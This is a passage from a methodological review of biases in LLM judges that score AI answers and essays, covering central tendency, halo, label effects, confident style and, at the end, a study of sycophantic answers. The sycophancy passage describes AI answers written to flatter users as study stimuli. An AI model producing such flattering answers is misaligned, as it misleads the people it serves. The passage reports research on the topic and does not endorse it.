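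However, an accurate judge could produce the same pattern. Human scores are partly luck, and some of the highest-scoring essays happened to get a generous marker. If an essay deserves 600 points but received 700, a judge that correctly gives it 600 will seem 100 points too severe. Some of the lowest-scoring essays had a harsh marker, so an accurate judge will seem too lenient on those. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it appears whenever someone selects cases by a noisy measurement and then measures them again.

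The English essays allowed a check, because two trained raters had scored each one independently. Sunkavalli sorted these essays by the first rater's score but compared the judges with the second rater. An overly generous score from the first rater may put an essay in the wrong group, but it doesn't affect the second rater's score. The second rater's average is therefore a fair reference for each group.

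The compression appeared on two of the four sets of essays. On both, all eleven judges became more severe relative to the second rater as the essays got better. The median effect was 14% of the score range on one set and 27% on the other. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first rater with the second in the same way, and on these two sets the effect was in the opposite direction. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the judges instead exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays, with a median effect of 8% of the range.

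LLM judges therefore compress scores for some kinds of essay but not others. Sunkavalli treats the Portuguese figures of 62 and 216 points as upper bounds. We can't infer from these essay results whether a judge will compress honesty scores for chatbot answers.

One could stretch compressed scores, for example by doubling each distance from 4 in the five-answer example, but this also doubles any noise. On the Portuguese essays, the small advantage of adjusting the spread as well as the average may have been chance. A more flexible method, which matched the judge's whole distribution of scores to the human one, left an error of 178 points, more than subtracting a constant did. It had only 100 essays to learn from and fitted their accidental features too.

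### Descriptions and scored examples

A grader may avoid the ends of a scale because it isn't clear what they mean. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used a scale with a description for every point to rate drawings rather than AI answers. In a common test for cognitive impairment, patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, and gave them to several LLMs with the descriptions.

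The descriptions did not prevent clustering. Of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 with a reference score of 5, it gave 60 a score of 4 and only 22 a score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet used the ends of the scale even less. The problem is not visible in a common measure of accuracy, the share of scores within one point of the reference, which was 92% for GPT-5.

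Some of this would happen with any imperfect grader. Scores can't go below 0 or above 5, so all errors at the ends go inward. The human reference scores may also contain errors, which would cause regression to the mean. A vision model the researchers trained on such drawings faced the same limits and erred toward the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The slopes of the two models' scores against the reference differed by only 0.049. GPT-5's extra compression toward the middle is therefore probably real, but much smaller than its errors at the ends suggest.

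Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could distinguish the drawings but tended to avoid extreme scores. As evidence that it could use the top score, they note that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a reference score of 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 drawings with a reference score of 5, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish a 4 from a 5. The argument is stronger at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings with a reference score of 0 and to only two of those with a reference score of 1, so it did distinguish the two groups, but its threshold for a 0 was too strict.

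Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score, helped mainly at the top of the scale. GPT-5 correctly scored 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%, but only 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%. Examples seem to help a judge place the boundaries between scores, which is consistent with the idea that GPT-5 had lacked a criterion for separating a 4 from a 5.

To test whether medical language made GPT-5 cautious, the researchers also removed that language from the prompt and presented the task as a judgement of image quality. The share of correct 5s fell to 5%, so caution about medical verdicts is unlikely to be the cause.

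Two further explanations remain untested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models acquire people's dislike of extreme ratings through training on human preferences. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the cause is the models' training texts, in which writers seldom judge business leaders harshly. The second would explain why low scores are especially rare, but not why GPT-5 gave so few drawings a 5.

### Labels, order and a single example

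In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five LLM judges score chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and compared the scores with human ones on two of their four datasets. The judges' scores tended towards the upper part of the scale. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, GPT-4o tended to give 4s, and Mistral Small gave 4s more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3's scores contradict Zhang and colleagues, who cite this study as a sign that LLM judges avoid extreme scores. Leniency or range restriction at the top would describe the judges' scores better than central tendency, unless the answers really were that good.

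Li and colleagues then replaced the scale's numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed, depending on the alteration and the dataset. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, up to 46% changed. Yet the overall distribution of scores stayed about the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B. A judge that often gave a 4 gave about as many when the 4 was called "B", so the preference seems to be for a level of quality rather than for the digit.

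*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses a more direct test that reverses the scale, so 1 stands for the best description and 5 for the worst. The study then converts the scores back and compares them with the scores a judge gives when it repeats the original task. A judge that writes "4" out of habit would give poor scores to good answers on the reversed scale. The test misses central tendency, because a 3 on a five-point scale remains a 3 when the scale is reversed.

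A single scored example in the prompt can cause clustering. When the prompt contained an example answer scored between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give other answers similar scores. With an example scored 5, this tendency was weaker and the judges agreed best with human scores. A judge shown only one average answer as a guide may therefore give scores that cluster in the middle. The clock study avoided this by including examples for every score.

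### More or fewer points on the scale

A longer scale offers more room for distinctions, but graders may not use the extra room. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks and included chatbot answers and summaries. Everyone could use fractions, so even the shortest scale allowed fine distinctions. The average human score and the average LLM score agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10, with 0–100 in between, so agreement did not steadily rise or fall as the scale got longer.

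The measure of agreement in that study falls when one group scores higher, spreads its scores less or ranks the items differently. The result therefore doesn't show which scale produces the least clustering. The best scale also differed between benchmarks. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no score range that worked best for all judges and datasets.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, offer more direct evidence that judges can leave extra points unused. Their LLM judges scored each AI answer in a pair separately. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score 17% of the time on a 9-point scale and 20% of the time on a 99-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ties fell from 35% to 24%.

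A yes-or-no question has no midpoint for a judge to choose, but fewer points don't necessarily make a trait rating sound. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how often 25 LLM judges changed their verdict when only the wording of the instructions changed. Of the four tasks, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 gave the least stable verdicts, even after the researchers merged the five scores into two categories. Part of the instability must therefore come from something other than the number of points, such as the vagueness of "coherence".

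### Using the judge's probabilities

An LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual method reports the most likely one. If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, both get a 4. Weighting each score by its probability would instead give the first answer 4.4 and the second 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows more generally that very different judgements can have the same most likely score.

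Judges are better at telling AI answers apart when their scores are weighted by probability. Wang and colleagues compared probability-weighted scores with the single most likely scores on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The weighted score picked the better answer more often in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, datasets and prompts. When judges scored each answer separately without first explaining their reasoning, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain came from pairs where the most likely scores were tied but the weighted scores differed. Liu and colleagues also found that weighted scores usually did better.

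The gain from using the weighted score depends on the judge spreading its probabilities over several scores, and reasoning reduces that spread. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before scoring, the standard deviation of its probabilities fell from about 10% to 4% of the scale. With so little spread, the weighted score hardly differs from the most likely one.

Weighting each possible score by its probability does not remove central tendency, and can make it slightly worse at the ends of the scale. If a judge gives a 70% probability to 7, the top score, and 30% to 6, the most likely score is 7 but the weighted score is 6.7. Any doubt about a top score can only lower the weighted score, because there is no higher score to balance it. This effect doesn't show up in the accuracy tests, which count only which answer in a pair scored higher. But with a cut-off at 7, weighting would make this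 answer fail.

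## Halo as one impression that spreads across several traits

Halo makes separate trait scores less informative than they look. If an answer's friendly tone leads an LLM judge to give it a higher score for honesty as well as warmth, the honesty score partly repeats the warmth score, so the two are not fully separate findings.

### Thorndike's army officers

The best-known early evidence comes from army officers who rated their men under separate headings. Leadership included decisiveness, tact and the ability to inspire others, while character included industry, loyalty and freedom from conceit. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, one rater's scores for the intelligence of 137 aviation cadets correlated .51 with his scores for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Thorndike reported that, for three other raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence,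 .39 with leadership and .28 with character.

Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even". A cadet's physique should be little help in guessing his intelligence, but the correlation of .51 between them would make it a fairly useful guide. Intelligence presumably has more to do with leadership than with physique, so accurate ratings should show a clearly higher correlation between intelligence and leadership, but it was only .58. A general feeling about each man, which Thorndike also used to explain the industrial ratings, would raise all the correlations together.

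Neither clue shows how much of the correlation was due to halo. The heading for physical qualities also covered voice, bearing and energy, which may well help an officer to lead, so some of the correlation between physique and leadership could be real.

### The unknown true correlation

Halo is the part of a correlation between trait ratings that exceeds the true correlation between the traits. *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020), a study of essays written in a second language, quotes Cooper's 1981 definition of halo as "putatively inflated correlations". The word "putatively" is apt because researchers rarely know the true correlation, so they usually only suppose that the observed one is inflated.

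In *Nature and consequences of halo error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) distinguished "true halo", the true correlation between traits, from "illusory halo", which comes from the grader. Eckes and Jin (2022) quote them in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* as saying that the two are impossible to separate in most field settings. Partly for this reason, Murphy et al. proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research.

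In a laboratory, researchers can choose how strongly the rated qualities are truly correlated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotapes for which this true correlation differed widely. Their ratings reflected the differences only weakly, and they overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small.

A short calculation shows how noise could produce the second result. Let V be the variance of the reference scores on each trait, r their true correlation, I the variance of the grader's impressions and N the variance of the noise. If the impressions are unrelated to the reference scores and nothing pulls the scores toward the middle, then:

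observed correlation = (rV + I) / (V + I + N)

Impressions raise the observed correlation because I appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Noise lowers it because N appears only in the denominator. If V = 2, I = 0.5 and N = 2, a true correlation of 0 produces an observed correlation of .11, while a true correlation of .80 produces one of only .47. The same grader with the same halo therefore seems to overestimate the correlation in the first case and underestimate it in the second. With these values, the two effects cancel when the true correlation is .20.

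Several studies had found that observed correlations between traits were lower than the true ones, which psychologists called negative halo. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990) reanalysed two sets of data and found support for the explanation that inaccurate ratings had hidden the halo. If an LLM judge's scores for honesty and warmth correlate less than an expert's, the judge may have less halo, or its scores may be noisier.

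### Halo that looks like central tendency

Suppose a grader forms an overall impression of each of the five answers, equal to the mean of its reference scores for honesty and warmth. The grader then scores each trait halfway between its reference score and that impression. Answer B, with reference scores of 2 for honesty and 5 for warmth, has an overall mean of 3.5, so it gets 2.75 for honesty and 4.25 for warmth. The full set of scores is:

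| Answer | Overall mean | Honesty score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| E | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Both columns still average 4, so the grader is neither lenient nor severe. But the correlation between honesty and warmth has risen from 0 to .60, and the standard deviation of each column has fallen from 1.41 to 1.12, or 79% of what it should be.

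A researcher who looked only at the honesty scores from the grader with halo would probably diagnose central tendency, because the slope that predicts them from the reference scores is 0.75, the same as for a grader who moves every score a quarter of the way toward 4. The researcher can tell the two graders apart by also looking at the warmth scores, because only moving scores toward 4 leaves the correlation between honesty and warmth at 0. With reference scores, the researcher can also check whether an answer's warmth helps to predict its honesty score. It does for the grader with halo, whose honesty score is three quarters of the reference score for honesty plus one quarter of the reference score for warmth.

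The spread shrinks here because the impression replaces part of the grader's judgement of each trait instead of being added to it.

### What each measure detects

Researchers most often measure halo by the correlations between traits or by the spread of one person's scores across traits (Fisicaro and Vance, 1994, *Comments on the Measurement of Halo*). For AI answers, the spread is measured across one answer's scores. Halo is supposed to raise the correlations and reduce the spread. With only two traits, the gap between an answer's two scores can be used as the measure of spread.

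Three graders score the five answers. The first is the one just described. The second likes B and D and gives them an extra point on both traits, but dislikes C and E and takes a point off their scores on both traits. The third has no halo and halves each score's distance from 4.

| Scores | Correlation of honesty and warmth | Average gap within an answer | Standard deviation of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
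| Reference scores | 0 | 1.6 | 1.41 |
| Averages each trait with the overall mean | .60 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| Adds or subtracts a point on both traits | .29 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| Halves each distance from 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

The gap between the two scores within an answer doesn't reveal the second grader's halo, because that grader moves both scores by the same amount. It also wrongly suggests halo in the third grader. This may be why the two measures disagreed about the police sergeants' ratings in Saal and colleagues' comparison. We can classify all three graders correctly from the correlation, but only because we know that the true correlation is 0.

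Residual correlations are an attempt to detect halo without that knowledge. If a grader likes answer B more than the many-facet Rasch model predicts, both of B's residuals will tend to be positive. Over many answers, this makes the residuals for different traits correlate. The model already accounts for overall quality, so good answers that score well on every trait don't count as halo by themselves.

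Residuals still don't reveal an impression that all graders share, and they can correlate even without halo because of real differences between answers. Suppose some answers are honest and cautious but cold and dull, while others are the reverse. An accurate grader's residuals for honesty and caution would then correlate, because a single number for overall quality doesn't account for the difference between the two kinds of answer.

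Researchers also use fit statistics to look for halo. These compare the size of a grader's residuals with the size the model predicts. A value of 1 is normal, a lower value means the scores are too predictable, and a higher value means they are too erratic. Eckes and Jin explain that halo can raise or lower the value. If all traits are about equally difficult, the model predicts similar scores on each, so a grader who gives identical scores is too predictable. If the traits differ greatly in difficulty, the model predicts different scores, and the same grader seems erratic.

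Eckes and Jin therefore tried a model by Jin and Chiu (2022) that sorts graders into two classes. Normal graders use a separate difficulty and separate thresholds for each trait, while halo graders use one general standard for all traits. In simulated data, the model classified over 99% of graders correctly. Eckes and Jin also applied it to essays from a German language exam. It fitted no better than the ordinary model, but in the second of two datasets it identified three of the 12 graders as possible cases of halo.

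The two authors argue that this model can separate true from illusory halo. That seems too strong, because the model detects halo only when a grader ignores differences in difficulty between traits. In the five-answer example, honesty and warmth are equally difficult on average, so they would give the model little information about halo. The model would also miss the halo if a grader accounted for every difference in difficulty but added a point to all the scores of an answer they liked.

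### Three accounts of the cause

Fisicaro and Lance (1990) described three ways in which halo could arise, which Eckes and Jin and Kim both summarise.

According to the general-impression account, a rater's overall opinion of an answer influences every trait score. Anything that improves that opinion should then raise all the scores, even for unrelated traits. Kim suggests that asking for an overall rating alongside the trait ratings could make this worse.

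In the salient-trait account, one trait stands out and affects the ratings of the others. Handwriting or a strong voice can stand out this way in exams, and a scoring form can encourage the effect by giving one trait more weight. This account predicts a one-way influence. If warmth is the salient trait, making an answer warmer should raise its honesty score, but making it more honest should not raise its warmth score.

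In the last account, inadequate discrimination, halo occurs when graders fail to tell the traits apart, for instance because they are tired or don't know the scoring guide. If so, halo should be greatest between traits with similar or vague descriptions, and should shrink once the descriptions become clearer.

Answer D has reference scores of 5 for honesty and 2 for warmth. If a general impression pulls each score halfway toward D's mean of 3.5, the grader gives D 4.25 for honesty and 2.75 for warmth. If warmth is salient and makes up half of the honesty score, the grader gives 3.5 and 2. A grader who can't distinguish the two traits at all might give 3.5 for both. Over all five answers, the correlations between honesty and warmth for these three graders are .60, .71 and 1, respectively. A stronger general impression would also produce .71, so the size of a correlation isn't enough to identify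 its cause.

Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared how well the accounts explained halo in people's ratings and found the general-impression account the most defensible. They wanted further tests with other rating methods and suggested that the kind of halo might depend on the setting. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, tested that suggestion by varying the setting in which people gave their ratings.

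The amount of halo seems to depend on the situation. In *Is halo error a property of the rater*, a 1992 study, halo was moderately stable when people rated the same individuals on the same pieces of work. In a field study of teacher ratings, it was very unstable when the teacher, the teacher's role or the semester changed. All of this evidence concerns people rating people, and halo may arise differently in an LLM judge.

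The choice of remedy for halo depends on its cause. Better definitions should help a grader who confuses honesty with warmth, but they would do less for one who understands the difference and likes the answer too much to apply it.

### Overlapping definitions

A scoring form can make scores correlate even if the grader does everything right. Suppose the form counts admitting uncertainty as part of both honesty and humility. When a chatbot admits that it may be wrong, both scores should rise. The correlation is real under those definitions, and only changing the form would reduce it.

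In Kim's study, four expert raters scored essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, one criterion at a time. Their scores correlated .61 for content and organisation and .51 for vocabulary and language use, but only .23 to .37 for the other pairs. Kim points out that the first two criteria concern the text as a whole, while the other two concern its language. The higher correlations are therefore probably partly real. A researcher who assumed that all four criteria should be unrelated would mistake the real part for halo.

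### Names and labels attached to an answer

A grader's opinion can also come from something outside the answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with ten LLMs that served as both authors and judges. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The judges then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality, coherence and suitability for telling as a story. Since every model picked from the same sentences, no judge could recognise its own writing style.

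For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score on every trait, by 0.29 to 0.57 points, and all ten judges gave higher overall scores with it. Who had actually made the selection made little difference. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with the "own" label and 4.50 with the "another language model" label, while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

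The selection was the same under both labels, so the label alone must have changed the scores. This conclusion doesn't require knowing the true correlation. Without labels, and after allowing for quality and severity, eight of the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections. The researchers excluded the other two judges from that analysis because those judges gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

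A label that raises all four scores resembles halo, but it affects the data differently. If every answer has the same label, the result is leniency or severity. If half the answers have one label and half have another, the scores on different traits will correlate slightly more. Take two unrelated traits whose reference scores have a variance of 2, as in the five-answer example. A label that shifts both by 0.42 points would raise their correlation from 0 to only about .02. A test for halo could easily miss this, although 0.42 points may be enough to change which chatbot scores higher. Hiding the author's name removes the label's effect, but a judge can still form an impression of the answer itself.

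Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, report what they call a halo effect from famous names. They asked an LLM which of two business models was more likely to succeed, and told it that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed one of them. The famous names shifted the choice by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with the unknown one.

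This is weaker evidence of halo than it seems. The LLM made a single judgement, so nothing could spread from one trait to another, and the study used only one pair of business models. Support from a rich and experienced investor may also improve a company's chances, in which case the LLM was right to consider it. It would be harder to justify using the sentence about the investor to judge how clearly the business model was described.

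### LLM judges and trained raters in the essay audit

Other researchers have described halo in LLM judges without naming it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, write that judges applying several criteria tend to give similar scores on all of them. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that a single underlying factor could account for most of the judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria. But an accurate judge would also produce both patterns if the true correlations between the criteria were high.

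*LLM Judges as Raters* compared LLM judges with trained human raters of student essays, and measured halo as the average correlation between residuals for different traits. The twelve judges averaged .26 on the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli first compared this with the trained raters of two sets of English essays, whose values were between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other. He had decided in advance that the judges had more halo if their average exceeded the human average by more than .10, and it exceeded that threshold by .016.

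The comparison mixed two languages, two kinds of student and two scoring forms, any of which could affect the residuals. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everybody's scores for each set. The result was reversed:

| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
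| First set | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Second set (long narratives) | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

On both sets, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as every judge. On the second set, two judges fell between the human raters, and the rest were below both.

The human values also changed, although the human scores were the same. They ranged from .00 to .26 when the model included only people and from .36 to .59 when it also included the judges. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores. With only two raters, it can count an impression they share as quality. When eleven judges are added, their scores largely determine the estimate, and whatever the two people share ends up in their residuals. If so, the first comparison may have hidden human halo, and the second may exaggerate it.

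Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. He acknowledges that he ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first, and might not have done so if the first had gone the other way. The audit therefore gives no good reason to believe that LLM judges have more halo than trained raters, but it doesn't prove they have less.

Raw correlations between traits would not have shown whether the judges' ratings had a halo error either. On the Portuguese essays, these correlations ranged from .48 to .79 for the judges, and the human scores had a correlation of .64. Much of this is probably true correlation, because students who write well in one respect tend to write well in others.

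The differences between judges on the Portuguese essays are easier to interpret because all twelve judges scored the same texts with the same form. The residual correlation was .15 for Sonnet 4.5 but .49 for Nova 2 Lite. A check for severity can't replace a check for halo, because Nova 2 Lite also had the average closest to the human scores, while Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge, had a residual correlation of only .20.

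### Scoring one trait at a time

If a judge scores five traits in one reply, each score can influence the next. To prevent this, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 Portuguese essays with a separate call for each trait, without access to their other scores. The median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six judges.

Separate calls can't remove an impression that the essay itself creates, because the judge reads the same essay each time. The remaining .16 may come from such impressions or from real relations between the traits. Part of the fall in correlation may be due to noise. Chance variation in a single call can affect all five scores together, whereas separate calls vary independently, and independent noise lowers correlations even if the judge's opinion stays the same. The fall in correlation doesn't establish that the separate scores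 were more accurate.

People can also rate one trait at a time, although this takes more effort. Kim's four experts scored each criterion in a separate session, with at least a week between sessions. Their scores on different criteria correlated at about .4 on average. Eleven newly trained raters scored all four criteria for each of the same 30 essays in one sitting, and their average correlations were between .74 and .79. The correlation between content and organisation was .61 for the experts and between .86 and .90 for the new raters. Separate sessions may have reduced halo, but so may the experts' greater experience, and Kim's design can't separate the two explanations.

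### The order of the criteria

Kim's main experiment tested whether the order of the criteria affects halo. Earlier eye-tracking research had found that raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion on the form and least at the rightmost. An early criterion might therefore influence the rest, especially if a similar criterion comes next.

The 11 new raters scored every essay three times, with at least a week between rounds. In one round the order was content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. In another it was reversed, and in a third it was random. The raters saw one criterion at a time and couldn't go back to change a score. Kim concludes that random order reduced halo in the group as a whole, but the measures don't agree:

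| Measure | Standard order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between criteria | .76 | .79 | .74 |
| Average variance within an essay | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Distinct levels of difficulty among criteria | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 |
| Raters flagged for halo | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Less halo should mean a lower correlation but more variance within an essay and more distinct levels of difficulty. Random order did best on the correlation and the levels of difficulty, standard order did best on the variance within an essay, and reverse order had the fewest flagged raters. Kim relied mainly on the levels of difficulty, which show whether raters on average treated some criteria as harder than others. As with Jin and Chiu's model, a rater could treat some criteria as harder and still let a general impression affect every score for an essay. The differences in correlation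 were also small, so the case for random order is weak.

This experiment provides no comparable evidence about LLM judges, but the order is easy to vary in a prompt. Camuffo and colleagues recommend that researchers who ask an LLM for several scores test both a different order and scoring each item separately. Chae and colleagues shuffled the four traits in every run. Shuffling keeps one trait from always coming first, but when a judge gives all its scores in one reply, the first score can still influence the others.

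## Fluent, polite and confident style as a source of halo

Graders can still see a chatbot's tone when its name is hidden. A polite, fluent or confident style causes halo if changing an answer's style but not its content changes its score on a trait that the style gives no evidence about.

### A warm lecturer and a cold one

In a classic experiment on this kind of influence, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *The Halo Effect*) showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a noticeable accent. Some students saw him act warmly and others coldly. All of them then rated how much they liked him, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

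Students rated the lecturer's likability at 5.48 on an eight-point scale in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the great majority of the second found it irritating.

To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. These students couldn't hear him, so the check doesn't rule out that he softened his accent when he acted warmly.

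Most of the students who were asked denied that their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version believed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Researchers therefore can't rule out halo by asking graders whether an answer's tone influenced them.

The experiment has two limits as a model for grading AI answers. The lecturer's words changed along with his manner. When he was warm he said he enjoyed class discussion, and when he was cold he said students wouldn't do the reading unless he tested them. The students also rated how they would feel about each feature if they took his course, and an accent may really be more irritating when an unpleasant person has it. Judging whether an answer's facts are correct leaves less room for such feelings.

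Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of halo from a strong one. In the weak form, people use their general impression to guess at something they can't observe. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgement even though they have all the information they need. A grader who doesn't know when the Berlin Wall fell might show the weak form by trusting an answer more when it is stated confidently. Giving the grader the correct date should reduce the weak form, but not necessarily the strong one.

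### The same answer in two styles

To test the claim on AI answers, researchers can rewrite each answer in two styles and check that both versions contain the same facts. One version might say, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, not 1991," and the other, "What a lovely topic for a speech! One small thing: the Wall fell in 1989, not 1991." One set of graders then scores the first version on each trait and a different set scores the second, or an LLM judge scores them in separate calls. The friendly version should score higher for warmth, but if it also scores higher for accuracy on average over many such pairs, the style must have caused the difference.

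Comparing two rewritten versions is safer than comparing an original with a rewrite, because rewriting may itself introduce changes. Including a version with a false date also helps, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 for accuracy would show no effect of style but would also miss the error.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) expresses the condition for an unbiased judge as an equation:

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

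Here x is the original input to the judge, T(x) is the same input after a change of style that preserves its facts and logic, s is the score, and E is the average over many repetitions. For trait ratings, the equation should hold only when the change of style is irrelevant to the trait. For example, if an answer is made friendlier, the equation should hold for accuracy but not for warmth.

A correlation between style and scores doesn't prove that style affects the scores. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's confident answers are correct but only 50% of its hesitant ones, and an accurate grader gives every correct answer a 6 for accuracy and every wrong answer a 2. The confident answers will average 5.2 and the hesitant ones 4.0, even though the grader ignored the wording. In the rewriting experiment, both versions of an answer are equally correct, so correctness can't explain any difference in their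 scores.

Nisbett and Wilson point out that ratings of different traits can also correlate because graders have different tastes. A football player might value a hearty manner and a muscular build, while a drama student values wit and a lean face. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men tend to have lean faces, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even if neither rating influences the other.

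### When style is also evidence

Style and content are hard to separate when a trait concerns how something is said. Courtesy is part of warmth, so a courteous rewrite should raise an answer's warmth score. Clear prose makes an answer easier to use, so it may deserve a higher helpfulness score. But neither courtesy nor clarity is evidence that the answer's facts are correct, so letting them raise its accuracy score would be an error.

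Teaching is a less clear case of halo. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who were told that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher than students who were told that he was cold. The description alone changed the ratings, but warm teachers may really teach better, so the students may have made a reasonable guess.

Hedges such as "may" and "probably" are the hardest case because they affect both style and content. "The Wall may have fallen in 1989" makes a weaker claim than "The Wall fell in 1989". If a chatbot is unsure of the date, removing the hedge makes the answer less honest, but if it has good evidence, the hedge is misleading. Researchers who treat hedges as mere style in an experiment therefore have to establish how certain the answer ought to be, as well as whether its facts are correct.

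One solution is to write four versions of each answer, combining a correct or false date with confident or hedged wording. A hedge may deserve credit in an honesty rating when the date is doubtful, but the wording should make no difference to a rating of whether the stated date is correct.

### Assertive answers and the errors people miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of people grading AI answers, found that assertive answers seemed more accurate than they were. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and were told to look up its facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

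These are the shares of answers marked as containing factual errors, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers marked errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers marked errors more often in the cautious answers. The crowdworkers marked errors in more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but in less than a tenth as many authoritative answers.

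The models wrote new answers for each instruction, so the content varied too. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Errors in the authoritative answers may also have been harder to find. The researchers' own checks account for differences in the number of errors, but not in how easy the errors were to spot. Those checks also covered only 300 answers across five instructions, or about 60 of each kind.

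Another part of the study is closer to a test of halo, although it doesn't concern style. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer the model wrote for a different request. This made the answer irrelevant, but it didn't make its facts false. Crowdworkers were told to judge each kind of error separately, and were given a correct but irrelevant answer as an example. They still marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people formed a bad opinion of the whole answer and then expected to find errors in it.

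The assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of .68 between assertiveness and quality. People may overrate confident answers, or good answers may seem more confident to them. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

### Flattery and its limits

Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that more flattering answers did not score higher on everything, so pleasant wording does not always improve the general impression. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write answers to people who described a conflict at work or in their private lives. The answers had five levels of support for the user: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative answer was polite and mildly supportive, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorified the user's point of view.

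One group of 501 people rated the answers about private conflicts, and another of 502 rated those about work. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 for perceived sycophancy, trust, competence and warmth, using several statements for each quality. The trust statements covered honesty and reliability.

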